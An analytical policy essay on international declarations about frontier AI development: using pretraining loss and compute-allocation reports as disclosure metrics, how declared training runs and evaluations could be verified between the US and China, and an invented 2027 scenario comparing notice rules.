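Developers calculate loss while they train a model, using text they have kept out of its training data. Each figure therefore has a date, and producing it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model is dangerous. Loss also gives some indication of capability, because predicting text well often takes some understanding of its subject. To predict the next line of a computer program, for example, a model has to capture something of what the program does. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

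A government could declare the loss it expects before a training run and the loss it measures afterwards, much as the 1990 nuclear protocol based its duties on a test's planned yield. Loss also has an advantage over compute when training becomes more efficient, because a model that matches an earlier one's loss with half the computation could fall below a compute threshold, but a loss threshold would still cover both.

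*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the loss figures OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. This shortens the time needed for a fall of 0.1 from four and a half years to less than eight months. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text.

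Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). States could agree to notify one another when a model reaches that loss, without agreeing to stop there. If China declared a model with a loss of 0.69, American officials would have reason to expect an unusually strong model, but they would not know whether it could break into a power grid.

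### What loss leaves out

Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why he would not rely on loss alone. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, lists three objections: loss does not show gains from reinforcement learning, it changes with the training setup and with how a developer formats the test, and limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

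The evidence for the first objection is strong. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pre-training, although they came out almost three years apart. A rule based on loss would have recorded very little progress while models became far more useful.

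Comparing models from two companies is harder still, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, the models' average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. Only the second model would cross a limit of 0.70. As Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any fixed limit.

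Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove that difference. Governments would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of training data. oaoage reports that without a common test, outsiders can compare only how quickly each company's loss is falling.

Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants Anthropic to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures track the dangers more closely, but they have the same weaknesses as evaluations. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a temporary limit on loss would be good, though not as good as other proposals, and would use it alongside other measures.

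Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Anthropic published its own curve within weeks, so even competitors can disclose such information to each other. The United States and China might find this harder, since each would help a military rival judge its progress.

### Reporting where the computing goes

A company can also report how it divides its computing power, without singling out any model. This idea comes from a debate about "pacing", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given capability level. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

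*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work and publish the total chip-hours for each category, perhaps every two weeks. In an example disclosure, 64 percent goes to research that makes AI more capable and 19 percent to serving customers. The rest goes to safeguards, other research, customer use that feeds back into training, and idle chips. An outside auditor would verify the figures, and the company would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as "non-capabilities".

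A regular report of the share of a country's computing that goes to capabilities research would be an activity declaration on a fixed schedule, so states would not have to agree on a threshold. If that share jumped from 20 to 60 percent, a rival would learn that something large was under way before any model was finished, but not what the work had produced.

The totals also need to be fairly accurate. Dean and Larsen think their basic method could not withstand determined attempts to mislead, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, then for a company with a million chips, each achieving 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the uncertainty over two weeks would be about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly three times the EU's threshold. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at large enrichment plants, where a small percentage of the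 material can be a lot of uranium.

Companies would also have to agree on which work makes AI more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but they want companies to be able to spend the remaining computing power on safety. The IAEA's Additional Protocol draws a comparable line by exempting basic science but covering work on an enrichment process.

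### Checking a declared training run

A rival can check some parts of a declaration without the declaring country's help. Suppose a country declares a training run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations on 100,000 chips, each achieving 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The run should take about 23 days. If each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the site should draw about 140 megawatts throughout. Satellites can find a building of that size, and analysts can estimate whether it has enough power.

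The same chips can be used to train one model, train five smaller ones or answer customers' questions. A monitor needs records from inside the data centre to tell these uses apart.

Existing chips can supply records for verification. An agreement could require operators to produce logs of how they used their machines, as Daley suggests. An auditor could then check whether the logged work and idle time add up to the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. The auditor could also take a copy of the model saved partway through a training run, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two should match except for small rounding differences.

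Repeating the training requires the code, the data and the weights, which American and Chinese companies would be very reluctant to give to the other country's inspectors. Daley's next step is therefore hardware that uses cryptography to prove how much computing a run used without revealing how the company trained the model. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

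Even modest records can reveal secrets. A monitor might learn from chip use and network traffic how quickly a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A long series of simple totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The other side can also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI, so a government has to consider what they might reveal in future. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in weapons inspections, but here AI also makes the inspector better at drawing conclusions.

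Daley wants monitoring channels that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country see what the monitors collected and kept. He also wants governments to test such systems jointly before their negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists spent two decades developing methods later used to verify the nuclear test ban, and he thinks that would be too slow for AI.

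If a monitor discovers an undeclared model only after its developer has trained and copied it, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Daley therefore favours checks during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

### Checking a declared evaluation

An evaluation is much harder to detect from outside than a training run. Even a thousand long attempts at a hacking task might use only one two-millionth of the computing in the training run above. No satellite could detect that, so a rival state depends almost entirely on the other state's cooperation to learn about it.

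The rival would have to confirm that the test took place, that the developer used the declared model and that the reported result is genuine. Cryptography can help confirm which model was used. A developer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the model's weights, and even a tiny change to them produces a different hash. If the developer gives the hash to a joint body when training ends, inspectors can compare it with the hash of the model on the testing machine. They don't need to receive the weights, but they do need to be sure which file the machine is running.

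To check the result, inspectors could choose tasks at random from an agreed set and watch the model attempt them on an isolated computer. This is possible with present machines, but it would reveal how the model solves the tasks, as well as any secrets contained in realistic hacking tasks.

Those answers also have commercial value, because a competitor can train its own model on them, a method called distillation. In September 2026, according to Lim and Kok, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. China called the accusation groundless. The US government would be wary of letting Chinese inspectors question an unreleased American model for hours, even if it had good reason to show that a test was honest.

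The two governments could start by reporting the date and subject of a test, the hash of the model and the number of attempts, but not the score. This would confirm that someone had looked for a particular danger. If they later wanted to share scores, they would need common methods, which the exchange Bessent expects could help develop.

### A hypothetical model released in July 2027

The following example is invented. Imagine that the United States and China have agreed on four separate rules, and that an American company follows this schedule in 2027:

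- It trains a model from 1 March to 31 May with 8 × 10²⁵ operations in total. Post-training makes the model much better at using software tools.
- It finishes testing the model for dangerous abilities on 15 June and finds nothing alarming.
- It releases the model on 1 July.
- On 1 September an outside researcher connects the model to new tools and shows that it can break into well-defended networks unaided. The company starts its own tests at once and confirms the finding on 8 September.
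- On 20 October a hospital discovers that criminals have used the model to get into its computers.

| Trigger | Rule in the example | When China hears | What China learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 14 days' notice of any run above 10²⁶ operations | Never | Nothing |
| Scheduled evaluation report | All results from each quarter, by the 15th of the next month | 15 July, then 15 October | First that tests found nothing alarming, then that the model can break into networks |
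| Capability notice | Within 7 days of confirming an ability on an agreed list | 15 September | The model can break into networks |
| Incident notice | Within 3 days of discovering a serious incident | 23 October | Criminals have used the model in an attack |

The capability notice gives the earliest warning of the danger, a month before the evaluation report and more than five weeks before the incident notice. But its date depends on when the company confirms the ability. If another month of tests delayed confirmation until 8 October, the capability notice would not be due until 15 October. The evaluation report would be due that day anyway, and it would include the September tests even if they were inconclusive.

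The July report would be accurate but falsely reassuring, because the testers had not used the tools that later brought out the ability. The incident notice would never arrive if no criminal used the model, or if nobody detected the misuse.

If only the size of the run changed, from 8 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the compute rule would require notice by 15 February, 198 days before the researcher's discovery. The other dates would stay the same. China would know that a large model was coming, and its experts could prepare to test it on release, but the notice would contain nothing about hacking. Notice would also be due by 15 February if the run stayed at its original size and the threshold were lowered to 10²⁵ operations.

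### Activities, capabilities or updates

Activity notices alone could be enough if their purpose is to prevent surprise. A country that hears of a large training run can ask questions, improve its defences and watch for the model's release. If the model becomes public, the country can test it without waiting for the other government to declare its capabilities. Notices help much less when a company uses a model only internally, because a rival might learn nothing about it beyond the size given in the notice.

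Daley accepts that his agreement would cover "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". That is a reasonable compromise while the most dangerous models still need large training runs. It becomes less reasonable as training gets more efficient and models gain abilities by computing for longer when people use them. In the hypothetical case, China received no notice of a training run only a fifth below the threshold.

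A duty to declare capabilities would address the danger directly, but rival states would struggle to agree on tests, and spies could learn from a notice which model to steal.

These objections are weaker when a dangerous model is already public. In the example, criminals could use the American model from 1 July, so keeping its hacking ability secret after September would protect nobody. China would want to repair its networks, and the United States would gain little from leaving them open to criminals. The two governments could use their incident channel for such warnings if their definition of a serious incident included discovering a dangerous ability in a widely available model. They would still have to decide how to warn each other without explaining how to carry out an attack.

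Activity notices could also carry a duty to update. A country would declare a large run before it started, then report the results of agreed tests within 14 days of completing them, whatever they showed. In the hypothetical case, China would receive notice of the larger run on 15 February, the first test results by 29 June and the alarming result by 22 September. That last date is a week later than under the capability rule, but no official would have to decide that the model was dangerous before reporting the result.

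Under START I, states similarly declared a forecast of a missile's throw-weight and corrected it later. AI tests, however, would produce several uncertain scores instead of a single number, and the other side would have to rely on the developer for much of the evidence.

This arrangement should give more useful warning than activity notices alone, and it avoids the hardest judgement in a capability rule. It still misses any model that never triggers the first notice. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the original model in the example would have no declaration to update. Governments could lower the threshold and accept more paperwork, or require updates for every model that a developer tests for the agreed dangers. Under the second option, they would also have to require developers to test.

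The duty to update would also need an end date. Researchers can find new ways to use a model years after its release, when the company may have already replaced it and dismissed the team that tested it. Governments might require new tests every three months while the company offers the model, and after that require a report only if someone brings the company new evidence. If a model's weights are public, other people can keep using and improving it after its developer stops, so the two governments would have to decide who should keep testing it.
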